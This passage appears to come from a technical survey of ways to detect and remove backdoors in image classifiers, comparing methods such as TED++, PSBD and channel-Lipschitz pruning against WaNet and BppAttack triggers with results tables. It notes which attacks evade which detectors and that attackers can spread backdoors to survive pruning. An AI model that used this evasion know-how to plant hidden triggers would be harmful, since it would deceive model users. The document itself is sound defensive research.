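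Nguyen and Tran tried this with 5,000 clean and 1,172 WaNet images from CIFAR-10, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. A calculation that is not from their paper shows how easily this can happen. If a share ε of the images carries the trigger and the group means are a distance D apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε) · D² to the variance along the line between the means. Here ε is 0.19, so the gap adds 0.154 · D². Ignoring other variation along that line, D must be at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the strongest natural variation before v points along the gap. Differences in pose or background could be large enough to hide a clear gap.

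Nguyen and Tran suggest instead that a few backdoor neurons dominate in older attacks but not in WaNet. That explanation is doubtful because Xu and Koffas later found prominent backdoor neurons in WaNet models.

Spectral signatures also failed on BadNets in tests by Li and colleagues, flagging 38.9% of the poisoned images and 51.2% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the method flagged half of the training set, and a random half would have contained more of the poisoned images.

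Two related methods did much better on WaNet in the same CIFAR-10 test. SPECTRE, which uses statistics less sensitive to outliers, also flagged half of the training set, but that half contained 95.1% of the WaNet images. SCAn tests whether the activations of images with the same label form two groups with different means. It flagged 89.1% of the WaNet images and only 3.4% of the clean ones.

### Beatrix: which channels are active together

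SCAn assumes that clean and triggered activations follow Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang et al., 2022) tested this assumption for attacks that give each image its own trigger and found that about 60% of the features did not follow a Gaussian distribution. The paper also cites an estimate that SCAn needs roughly 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more.

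Their own detector, Beatrix, compares how channels respond together:

1. Run the image through the network and take the activations of an intermediate layer. Each channel i gives a list of values a_i, one for each position k in its output map.
2. For every pair of channels, multiply their values position by position and add up the products. The results form the Gram matrix: G_ij = Σ_k a_ik · a_jk.
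3. Repeat this with the activations raised to several powers p: G_ij(p) = ( Σ_k a_ik^p · a_jk^p )^(1/p).
4. Compare the entries with those of clean images that have the same label, and flag the image if they deviate too much.

Suppose two channels have the values (4, 0) and (4, 0) for one image, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) for another. Each channel's average is 2 in both images, so comparing averages shows no difference. The Gram entry for the pair is 16 in the first image and 0 in the second, because the channels respond at the same position only in the first. Higher powers give more weight to strong, concentrated responses.

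The defender needs access to the activations and a small set of clean images. To find the target class, Beatrix also compares whole distributions of activations without assuming they are Gaussian.

Ma and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.1% on attacks that use a different trigger for each image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier detector. F1 combines detection rate and precision (the share of flagged images that carry a trigger). WaNet applies the same warping field to every image and BppAttack applies the same rounding rule, so the 91.1% score is not a detection rate for either attack.

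### TED and TED++: neighbours from layer to layer

TED (2024) tracks an image through the whole network. A genuine aeroplane image should stay close to other aeroplane images, while a frog image with the trigger should start near images of other classes and move towards the aeroplanes only in later layers.

At each layer, TED sorts a set of clean images by how close their activations are to the incoming image's. The incoming image's rank at that layer is the position of the first clean image whose true class matches the model's prediction for the incoming image. A genuine aeroplane image might have ranks of 4, 2, 1 and 1 at four successive layers, while a frog image with a trigger might have ranks of 9, 22, 14 and 1. Both end at 1 because the network ends up classifying both as aeroplanes.

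The defender then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the rank sequences of clean images, which finds a few typical patterns of variation. The test statistic is the squared error left after rebuilding the new image's sequence R from those patterns:

e = ‖ R − R̂ ‖²

where R̂ is the rebuilt sequence. A large error means that the image moved through the layers in an unusual way.

Ranks ignore absolute distance, so an image far from every clean image still has a nearest neighbour and can have a perfect rank. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance limit to prevent this. The limit comes from the spacing of nearby clean images and forms a "tube" around each class. If an image at any layer is farther than the limit from the nearest clean image of its predicted class, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank at that layer.

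With five clean images per class, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.917 for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.914 on GTSRB. The original TED did better on CIFAR-10 (0.965) and equally well on GTSRB (0.914), although TED++ did better on average across nine attacks. As the number of clean images per class decreased on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of TED++ fell gradually from 0.952 with 20 to 0.887 with two, while that of TED fell from 0.866 with 20 to 0.756 with ten, then rose to 0.965 with five.

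Extra clean images should not make detection much worse, so chance probably explains part of TED's variation. The CIFAR-10 AUROCs for WaNet are all multiples of 0.0004, as they would be if each test used 50 triggered and 50 clean images. An AUROC of 0.92 from such a test has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.05 difference between TED and TED++ is weak evidence that TED is better.

TED++ needs at least two clean images of a class to judge inputs that the model assigns to that class. If the predicted class has no clean images, Le and colleagues use the most probable class that does. With clean images for only 60% of the classes, the AUROC for WaNet fell to 0.787 on CIFAR-10 and 0.858 on GTSRB.

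### SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC: scaling the pixels or the parameters

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by each of several factors and caps the results at 255. Its score is the share of these brighter copies that keep the label predicted for the original, and a high share suggests a trigger. The method needs no clean images and no access beyond the predicted labels, so a customer of an online service could use it.

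The cap is a problem for faint triggers. If the factor is 3, every value above 85 becomes 255, which erases all edges between brighter pixels and any warping of those edges. A BppAttack image would have at most 12 levels left per channel instead of 32. The network may not recognise either trigger after this.

For WaNet, Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.725 on CIFAR-10 and 0.301 on GTSRB. The GTSRB result is worse than guessing because the clean signs kept their labels more consistently than the triggered ones. Many GTSRB pictures are dark, and brightening a dark sign may leave it easy to recognise. Even with the easy-to-detect BadNets trigger, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 32.9% of clean images while catching 81.9% of triggered ones in a test by Xu and Koffas.

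IBD-PSC, also from 2024, scales parameters inside the network instead of changing the image. It multiplies the scale γ and shift β of several batch normalisation layers to make their outputs larger, then checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Le and colleagues describe its consistency measure as an entropy.

This does more than multiply all activations by the same factor, because each batch normalisation layer still subtracts its old average. Suppose that average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so an input of 3 normally gives an output of 1. If scaling the previous layer raises the input to 4.5, the output rises to 2.5. Channels that were already above average gain the most. The prediction for a clean image often changes, while a strong backdoor response can keep a triggered image in the target class.

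IBD-PSC needs the model's weights and a few clean images. Its AUROC for WaNet was 0.974 on CIFAR-10 and 0.886 on GTSRB. It is weak against backdoors that work only on images from chosen source classes, with an AUROC of 0.485 on one such attack.

### PSBD: switching off parts of the network

PSBD, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, looks for poisoned images in a training set. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data, then switches off randomly chosen activations while the network makes predictions. This technique, called dropout, is normally used during training.

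Li and colleagues first measured how much the model's confidence varied between runs with dropout. This separated triggered images from clean ones for BadNets but not for WaNet, where confidence on triggered images sometimes varied as much as on clean images or more. They then compared predictions with and without dropout. On CIFAR-10, at a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions for clean images changed, almost always to the target class, while predictions for triggered images hardly ever changed.

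The test statistic is the average loss of confidence in the original prediction c:

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) · Σ_i P_c,i(x)

where P_c is the confidence without dropout and P_c,i the confidence in the i-th of k runs with it. In their first experiments on changes of class, Li and colleagues used three runs. If a clean image's confidence falls from 0.95 to an average of 0.10, its PSU is 0.85. If a triggered image's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.97, its PSU is 0.01. PSBD flags images with a low PSU.

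The defender needs clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set, but not their labels. PSBD uses these images to choose a dropout rate at which about 80% of their predictions change, while predictions across the whole training set change much less. It then sets the threshold at the value that a quarter of the clean images fall below. PSBD would therefore probably flag some images even in a clean training set, so it doesn't show whether there is a backdoor.

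Li and colleagues think that training biases many neurons towards the target class, so predictions for clean images shift to that class once dropout removes the images' distinguishing features. In example images, the last layer's activations for clean and triggered copies became almost identical under dropout, which fits this explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, predictions for clean images shifted mainly to a class other than the target, but PSBD still worked because predictions for triggered images stayed the same.

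The table gives the percentage of WaNet images and of clean images that each method flagged at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Method | CIFAR-10: WaNet / clean | GTSRB: WaNet / clean | Tiny ImageNet: WaNet / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 45.6 / 50.5 | 47.6 / 50.2 | 47.8 / 50.2 |
| SPECTRE | 95.1 / 45.0 | 52.4 / 49.7 | 52.2 / 49.7 |
| SCAn | 89.1 / 3.4 | – | – |
| STRIP | 5.0 / 10.1 | 3.7 / 10.9 | 8.7 / 8.2 |
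| SCALE-UP | 86.9 / 25.1 | 12.9 / 30.6 | 44.6 / 25.4 |
| PSBD | 100 / 11.6 | 99.6 / 11.5 | 95.9 / 8.6 |

PSBD has the highest detection rate on all three datasets, but it also flags many clean images. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 poisoned images, its false-positive rate of 11.6% means a developer would discard about 5,200 clean images along with all the poisoned ones. With SCAn, the developer would discard only about 1,500 clean images but miss over 500 poisoned ones. Li and colleagues did not run SCAn on the other two datasets because it took too long.

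These results apply to a developer who trains on data from others, not to WaNet's intended victim.

### What each method requires

The table combines these requirements with the AUROCs that Le and colleagues measured for WaNet on incoming images.

| Method | Access | Clean images | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Output probabilities | Some, from several classes | 0.456 | 0.456 |
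| SCALE-UP | Predicted labels | None | 0.725 | 0.301 |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | A few | 0.974 | 0.886 |
| TED | Activations at many layers | Some, with labels | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| TED++ | Activations at many layers | At least two per class, with labels | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| Beatrix | Activations | A small set | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | Training set and activations | None | – | – |
| PSBD | Training set and control of training | 5% of training-set size, no labels | – | – |

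Neither Li and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested BppAttack. A method that works on WaNet may also work on BppAttack, since both backdoors have prominent features.

All the WaNet rates in both tables come from ResNet-18, so they do not show how well the methods work on vision transformers. STRIP and SCALE-UP use only the model's outputs and would run on a transformer unchanged. TED and TED++ could compare token vectors instead of channel activations. IBD-PSC would need more adaptation, because vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation. Researchers have studied the backdoor direction in transformers, defined as the average difference between activations on triggered and clean copies of the same images.

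These methods also assume that each image has one label. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) name PSBD among the defences whose single-label assumption does not hold for object detectors, which locate and label many objects in one image.

### Does a fainter trigger need stronger features?

If Xu and Koffas are right that a fainter trigger needs stronger features, WaNet and BppAttack should be easier to detect from activations than visible triggers are.

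The arithmetic of the last layer supports only a weaker claim. That layer computes the score of class c from the features h as s_c = w_c · h + b_c. To move an image from its true class y to the target class t, the trigger must change the features by some Δh for which

(w_t − w_y) · Δh > s_y − s_t

The right-hand side is the true class's lead on the clean image, which doesn't depend on how much the trigger changes the pixels. A faint trigger must therefore produce the same minimum change in this direction from a smaller change in the input. This requires the network to be more sensitive to the faint trigger, but the features need not change more than they would for a visible one.

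Xu and Koffas found prominent features in WaNet and BppAttack, and their removal experiments on CIFAR-10 also fit the conjecture. Across four pruning methods, the average attack success rate (ASR) after pruning was 2.6% for WaNet and 7.4% for BppAttack, compared with 33.9% for BadNets and 39.7% for a blended image. Pruning can remove a backdoor more easily if it sits in a few conspicuous neurons.

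On ImageNet200, the order was different. After three removal methods, the average ASR was 49.2% for WaNet, 31.0% for BadNets, 18.2% for the blended image and 2.2% for BppAttack. The CIFAR-10 detection rates do not support the conjecture either. SCAn flagged 100% of BadNets images and 89.1% of WaNet images, and the AUROC of IBD-PSC was 0.996 for BadNets and 0.974 for WaNet.

The clearest counterexamples are AdvDoor, Narcissus and Grond, which make small pixel changes and have weak backdoor features. Grond changes CIFAR-10 pixels by at most 8 units out of 255, yet IBD-PSC detected none of its images, at false-positive rates between 4.8% and 10.3%. Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, which activates features that the network already associates with the target class. The network's internal features for a triggered image can then resemble those for a genuine image of that class.

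A warp or a coarser colour scale has no natural connection with aeroplanes, so the network has to learn a separate response to it. That could explain the prominent features of WaNet and BppAttack, but a BadNets patch is also unrelated to aeroplanes. The trigger's relation to the target class may therefore matter as much as the number of pixels it changes.

Spectral signatures fail on WaNet, but this does not refute the conjecture. The method finds only the direction of greatest variation, and it also missed BadNets in Li and colleagues' tests. SCAn's success on CIFAR-10 shows that WaNet images can form a distinct group even where spectral signatures miss it.

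The 12 attacks that Xu and Koffas compared also differ in how the attacker trains the network and labels the images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pixel changes. A better test would vary the strength of one trigger and keep everything else the same. For example, researchers could train BppAttack networks with three, four, five and six bits per value and measure how much the trigger changes the features in each network.

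## Trigger-sensitive channels in the weights of convolutional networks

The weights of a trained model limit how strongly each channel can react to a change in the input image. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) used this limit to find suspicious channels without running the network on any images. Their method, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), then removes those channels.

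### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues first needed a way to measure how much a channel has to do with the backdoor. They defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel k as

TAC_k = (1/n) · Σ_x ‖ F_k(x) − F_k(T(x)) ‖

where x runs over n clean images, T(x) is the triggered copy of x, and F_k is the channel's output map. The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. If a channel's output at four positions is (1, 0, 2, 0) for a clean image and (1, 3, 2, 4) for its triggered copy, the difference is (0, 3, 0, 4), which has length 5. TAC is the average of such lengths over all the images.

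Lengths are never negative, so a rise in one image can't cancel a fall in another. This makes TAC suitable for WaNet, which brightens a given pixel in some images and darkens it in others.

Xu and Koffas plotted TAC for 512 channels near the end of a ResNet-18 and found much higher values in backdoored models than in clean ones. They zeroed the weights of every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold. For each of ten attacks, some threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. The backdoors therefore depended on channels that the network did not need to classify ordinary images accurately.

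A defender cannot calculate TAC because the formula requires the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor can use TAC to check whether a measurement that a defender could make identifies the same channels.

### From filter weights to a bound

CLP's measurement comes from the Lipschitz constant, which describes how sensitive a function is to its input. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

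‖ g(x) − g(x′) ‖ ≤ L · ‖ x − x′ ‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is 3, no change to the input can produce a change in the output more than three times as long.

When one layer feeds into the next, their constants multiply to give an upper limit for the whole chain. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has a constant of 1, so it drops out. For channel k of layer l this gives

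L_k ≤ s_k · (product of the limits of all earlier layers)

where s_k is the limit for the channel's own filter. All channels in a layer receive the same input, so the product is the same for each of them. CLP therefore ignores it and compares only the values of s_k within a layer.

To calculate s_k, the program arranges the filter's weights in a matrix W_k, with one row for each input channel and one column for each position in the grid. It then takes the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Batch normalisation multiplies the filter's output by a constant, so the program includes that constant too:

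s_k = |γ_k| / √(σ_k² + ε) · ‖W_k‖

Suppose two filters each have one input channel and the same four weights, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. With a single row, the spectral norm is just the length of the row, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.5. The filters differ only in their batch normalisation:

| | γ | σ | γ / σ | s_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Filter B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6 | 3.0 |

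If the vector of changes to the four input values has length 0.1, the output at that position can change by at most 0.1 for filter A and 0.3 for filter B. Judged by their weights alone, the two filters would seem equally sensitive.

CLP removes every channel for which

s_k > mean + u · standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the s_k values in the same layer. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation 0.4 and u = 3, the threshold is 2.2, so CLP removes filter B and keeps filter A. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. On a ResNet-18 the whole procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

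The values that CLP compares only approximate the true upper limits. A filter slides over the image, so one changed pixel can affect several outputs, which the small matrix W_k does not take into account. For a 3 by 3 filter, the true limit can be anywhere from one to three times ‖W_k‖, a range that follows from standard matrix inequalities and does not appear in the CLP paper. Zheng and colleagues accept the approximation because the exact calculation needs a great deal of time and memory. The approximation could put two channels in the wrong order if their values are close.

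### Why the bound can stand in for TAC

The definition of the Lipschitz constant leads directly to a link with TAC. Taking the triggered copy as the second input and averaging over the images gives

TAC_k ≤ L_k · (average length of the trigger's change to the pixels)

A channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant, and a fainter trigger requires a larger one for the same reaction. BppAttack with dithering changes a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 norm of about 150 in units of pixel value. A 3 by 3 patch that changes each of its 27 values by 128 has an L2 norm of about 665. For the same TAC, the minimum constant is more than four times as large for BppAttack as for the patch.

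This reasoning has two gaps. First, a large constant doesn't imply a large TAC, because the constant describes the worst possible input. A channel may be very sensitive to a pattern that is unrelated to the trigger and appears in no real picture. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) similarly objects that CLP ignores the data, which are crucial for exposing a backdoor.

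The second gap is that sensitivity can build up over several layers. The inequality covers all the layers from the pixels to the channel, while CLP compares filters within one layer. If earlier layers do most of the amplifying, no single filter has to stand out. Xu and colleagues point out that the CLP paper does not thoroughly discuss how single channels' constants relate to the whole network's.

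Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the bound picks out the right channels. Zheng and colleagues plotted it against TAC for each layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and found a strong correlation. Most channels with an extremely high TAC also had an unusually high bound. They showed this plot only for BadNets, so the evidence for WaNet and BppAttack is indirect and comes from what happens when CLP removes the channels.

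The bound might also complement trigger inversion. Xu and colleagues note that a steeper response around triggered images leaves a smaller region in which the trigger works, making the trigger harder to reconstruct. WaNet and BppAttack use extra training meant to produce such a narrow response. This training may help hide their triggers from Neural Cleanse while making some channels more conspicuous in the weights, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

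### What CLP does to the two backdoors

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on WaNet but not on BppAttack. On CIFAR-10 it cut WaNet's ASR from 99.67% to 0.56% and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet the ASR fell from 99.92% to 1.57%. CLP also cut the ASR of an all-to-all BadNets attack from 93.89% to 1.06%, which makes sense because the bound measures sensitivity and does not depend on a single target class.

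Xu and Koffas tested CLP on both triggers. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WaNet | 99.37 | 2.12 | 93.60 | 91.53 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BppAttack | 99.93 | 1.89 | 94.19 | 93.37 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | WaNet | 99.77 | 18.14 | 98.69 | 90.14 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | BppAttack | 99.93 | 2.29 | 98.69 | 97.16 |
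| ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt-Small | WaNet | 99.97 | 99.78 | 81.24 | 77.18 |
| ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt-Small | BppAttack | 92.74 | 2.34 | 81.36 | 80.10 |

CLP removed BppAttack in all three cases with little loss of clean accuracy. It also removed WaNet on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs the ASR was still 18.14% after pruning and clean accuracy had dropped by 8.5 points. On ImageNet200 it left WaNet's backdoor intact and lowered clean accuracy by four points, so it must have removed channels needed for ordinary images and kept those that carried the backdoor.

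CLP's failure on WaNet may not be due to the number of classes or the image size, because the network changed along with the dataset. CLP did badly in general on InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional design than ResNet-18. Of the eight older attacks that Xu and Koffas tried on ImageNet200, six still had an ASR above 60% after CLP. BppAttack was one of the two exceptions.

Two other results suggest that the network matters more than the number of classes. CLP removed WaNet from a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten, CLP failed against a simplified version of Grond in an InceptionNeXt, lowering the ASR only from 96.81% to 96.57%. In a ResNet-18, it reduced the ASR of AdvDoor, an attack with the same trigger, to 6.13%. Neither comparison is perfect, since Tiny ImageNet's pictures are much smaller than those in ImageNet200, and AdvDoor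 labels its poisoned images differently from Grond.

The threshold u may be part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that the best u varied between network designs. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work on the others. They recommend 3 to 4 because it generalises well, but they tested only ResNet, VGG and SENet designs. A defender cannot tune u by watching the ASR fall, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. The defender can only monitor clean accuracy, which on ImageNet200 would not have shown whether WaNet's backdoor remained.

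An attacker who controls training can also spread the backdoor over the network so that pruning no longer removes it.

### Why Fine-Pruning failed in one place and worked in another

Fine-Pruning, from 2018, is an older way to choose which channels to remove. As *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes it, the defender:

1. runs clean images through the network and averages the activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer;
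2. removes the channels with the lowest averages;
3. fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean images to recover lost accuracy.

Fine-Pruning assumes that backdoor channels are dormant until the trigger appears, but a channel with a high TAC can also be active on clean images. If its average activation is 2 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones, it reacts strongly to the trigger but does not meet Fine-Pruning's criterion for removal. Such channels are plausible in a WaNet model because a channel that responds to slightly displaced edges may also respond to ordinary edges.

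Nguyen and Tran (WaNet) and Wang and colleagues (BppAttack) reported that Fine-Pruning did not remove their backdoors. In Xu and Koffas's experiments, however, it cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 4.60% for WaNet and 18.89% for BppAttack. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of the same models after Fine-Pruning and after other removal methods.

| Method | WaNet | BppAttack | BadNets | Blended image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
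| Fine-Pruning | 4.60 | 18.89 | 71.71 | 99.99 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.99 | 3.40 | 43.96 | 99.61 |
| FT-SAM | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.84 | 1.73 |
| ANP | 0.49 | 2.97 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| CLP | 2.12 | 1.89 | 49.02 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning alone worked better than Fine-Pruning in every column, even though it used only 1% of the training data and Fine-Pruning used 5%. The fine-tuning step therefore most likely explains Fine-Pruning's success against WaNet and BppAttack. The two attack papers seem to have tested pruning alone, tracking clean accuracy and ASR as the number of pruned channels increased. If so, their results do not contradict those of Xu and Koffas.

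Zheng and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. In their WaNet model on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 9.37% after fine-tuning alone, compared with 1.03% after Fine-Pruning. The difference was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 97.45% and 23.70% respectively. Both methods used the same number of clean images in each test, so the pruning did help.

Several differences in set-up could explain this. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, while Xu and Koffas poisoned 5%. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data affect how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Fine-Pruning does not specify how many channels to remove. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses a version as a baseline that tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and takes the highest that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of its original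 level.

How the attacker trained the model also matters. When Wang and colleagues added a technique to make BppAttack persist, most of the backdoor survived fine-tuning. Xu and Koffas mention no such technique in their training of BppAttack, and fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 3.40%. Measuring the ASR of the original attackers' models after pruning and again after fine-tuning would settle the question directly.

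FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that corrects channels with unusually large weights, was the most reliable method for these two triggers. It left an ASR of at most 1.05% for both on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet200. However, it lowered WaNet's clean accuracy on GTSRB from 98.69% to 92.18%, and on ImageNet200 the default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas shortened the training.

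### From pruning to a verdict

These results concern backdoor removal, and none of them shows that CLP can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. A customer who runs CLP gets a list of removed channels, but still needs to know whether the list would have looked different for a clean model.

With u = 3, CLP would probably remove some channels from a clean model too. A ResNet-18 has about 4,800 convolutional channels. If the values of s_k in each layer followed a normal distribution, about six of these channels (0.135%) would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of finding none would be well under 1%. A detector that reported a backdoor whenever CLP removed a channel would flag nearly every clean model.

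A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms. At u = 5, a normal distribution would produce one such channel per roughly 700 clean networks. However, real weights need not follow a normal distribution, and a few naturally sensitive channels would invalidate the estimate. The defender would have to measure the largest outlier in many clean models of the same design and set the threshold from those measurements. Zheng and colleagues' main experiments don't provide them because they apply CLP only to backdoored models.

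*MARS* (2025) comes closer to using the bound for detection. It defends federated learning, in which many participants, some of whom may be attackers, train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. MARS uses Lipschitz constants to calculate an upper limit on what it calls a neuron's backdoor energy. It criticises CLP as imprecise because removing too many channels damages clean accuracy and removing too few leaves the backdoor working.

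A federated learning server receives many copies of the same model at once, most of them presumably free of backdoors, and can compare them with each other. A customer who downloads a single network cannot make that comparison, so success in federated learning would not show that the bound can identify a single backdoored model on its own.

A trained detector can also use singular values, the largest of which is the spectral norm, as one of several inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists them among the features that can reveal tampering, along with simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean of the weights. The detector can learn from examples what clean models look like, so the defender does not have to assume a normal distribution.

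Other work has continued to focus on repairing models. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), which describes CLP as the first defence that needs no data, proposes combining a pruned copy of a network with the backdoored original. *Rethinking Lipschitzness Data-Free Backdoor Defense* (CIKM 2025) revisits CLP's approach. A repair that takes seconds and needs no images may be enough for a customer who only wants a safer model. Rejecting backdoored uploads to a repository requires a score with a known false-alarm rate and, for vision transformers, a different measurement of the weights.

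## Alignment between early weights and the target class in vision transformers

The channel Lipschitz bound relies on convolutional filters followed by batch normalisation, a structure that standard vision transformers don't have. Karayalçin and colleagues look instead at what a transformer's early layers add to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that passes through the network. In models with a WaNet or BppAttack backdoor, some of the early weights already point towards the target class. A defender can check for this without the trigger or any images. The idea came from experiments on backdoors with known triggers.

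### The backdoor direction

Take n clean images x, make a triggered copy T(x) of each, and run both through the network. With a_l(x) for the residual stream after layer l, the backdoor direction at that layer is

r_l = (1/n) · Σ_x ( a_l(T(x)) − a_l(x) )

Averaging cancels effects that depend on the image and keeps what the trigger adds to every image. r_l can therefore miss a strong effect, unlike the trigger-activated change used for convolutional channels. If a trigger raises a value in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, the corresponding entry of r_l is zero.

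Karayalçin and colleagues calculated one version of the direction from the [CLS] token alone, which the network uses for its final prediction, and another from all tokens. Most of their models came from BackdoorBench and were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. The attacks included WaNet, BppAttack, SSBA (called ISSBA in the BppAttack paper), which changes every image differently, and TrojanNN, whose trigger is a fixed patch.

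A single direction can describe a backdoor only if the trigger has a roughly linear effect inside the network. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* earlier scored 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 for this property, using linear regression to predict the change in a layer's output from the change in its input. Karayalçin and colleagues used steering as a more direct test. They added the direction r_l to the activations of clean images and measured how many moved to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and measured how many returned to their true class. Both interventions worked in suitable layers, so the direction affects the model's prediction and is not just a by-product of the trigger.

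Steering is weaker evidence in the last few layers. By then the network represents a triggered image as an image of the target class, so the direction r_l contains evidence for that class as well as for the trigger. Adding evidence for "airplane" would push images towards "airplane" in a clean network too. Karayalçin and colleagues also warn that subtracting the direction in late layers may stop the model from ever predicting the target class.

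### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering has to be repeated for every image. Weight orthogonalisation makes the change permanent. For each chosen matrix W that writes into the residual stream, it calculates

W′ = W − r̂ · (r̂ᵀ · W)

where r̂ is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1. The new matrix can write anything except a component along r̂. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have written (2, 1), the component along r̂ is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the backdoor direction.

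Over 33 models, this cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The 97.7% average must leave out some models in the supplement with lower ASRs. Three BadNets models on CIFAR-100 had ASRs of 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%, and including them would put the average below 97.7% even if every other model had an ASR of 100%.

The results for the CIFAR-100 models with a 5% poisoning rate show patterns that are not visible in the averages. All figures are percentages. Recall is the share of genuine target-class images that the model recognises.

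| Attack | ASR before / after | Robust accuracy after | Clean accuracy before / after | Target-class recall before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 / 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 / 81.8 | 91 / 70 |
| Blended image | 99.5 / 53.9 | 22.8 | 82.5 / 81.9 | 92 / 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 / 0.0 | 69.8 | 71.4 / 70.9 | 75 / 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 / 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.3 / 82.8 | 89 / 74 |
| BppAttack | 98.2 / 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.9 / 71.7 | 73 / 38 |
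| TrojanNN | 99.7 / 0.0 | 55.7 | 83.1 / 81.6 | 90 / 0 |

Removal nearly always either worked completely or failed badly, as it did for the blended image. The recall figures must describe a single class, because a recall of 0% would otherwise be incompatible with a clean accuracy of 81.6%. The supplement does not specify which class, but it is presumably the target class.

The repaired WaNet model recognises only 14 of the 100 genuine test images of the target class, down from 75. This loss barely lowers clean accuracy, because one class in 100 contributes at most one percentage point. If the target class were a speed-limit sign, the repaired model would be safe from the trigger but would miss most of the real signs. The drop also confirms that the backdoor direction overlaps with the evidence the network uses to recognise the target class.

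The damage was smaller on Tiny ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 10%. WaNet's ASR fell from 99.5% to 0.7%, and recall from 94% to 70%.

Orthogonalisation requires the trigger, so it is more a research tool than a defence. The method in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) also requires the trigger. It subtracts a backdoor's contribution from the weights of CLIP-based transformers, which removes about 99% of the backdoor and keeps 96% of clean accuracy on average. A customer without the trigger could use the method in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), which needs only a few clean images. It widens the gap between the model's score for the suspected backdoor class and its scores for the other classes, then prunes channels. Its developers report that it works on convolutional networks and vision transformers with 0.1% of the training data, which would be 50 images for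 CIFAR-10.

### When the trigger reaches the [CLS] token

Steering at each layer in turn shows how information about the trigger moves through the network. With a fixed trigger such as a BadNets patch, the all-token direction works from the earliest layers, but the [CLS] direction works only near the end. With WaNet, BppAttack and SSBA, the [CLS] direction starts to work in the middle layers, around layer 5 or 6 for SSBA on all three datasets. Most of the rise in ASR happens within two or three layers.

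Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each image patch can reveal the trigger. WaNet and BppAttack disturb the whole image in much the same way, so many patches can contain the same kind of evidence, whatever their position. Once the early layers have detected this evidence, attention can collect it from many tokens and pass it to [CLS].

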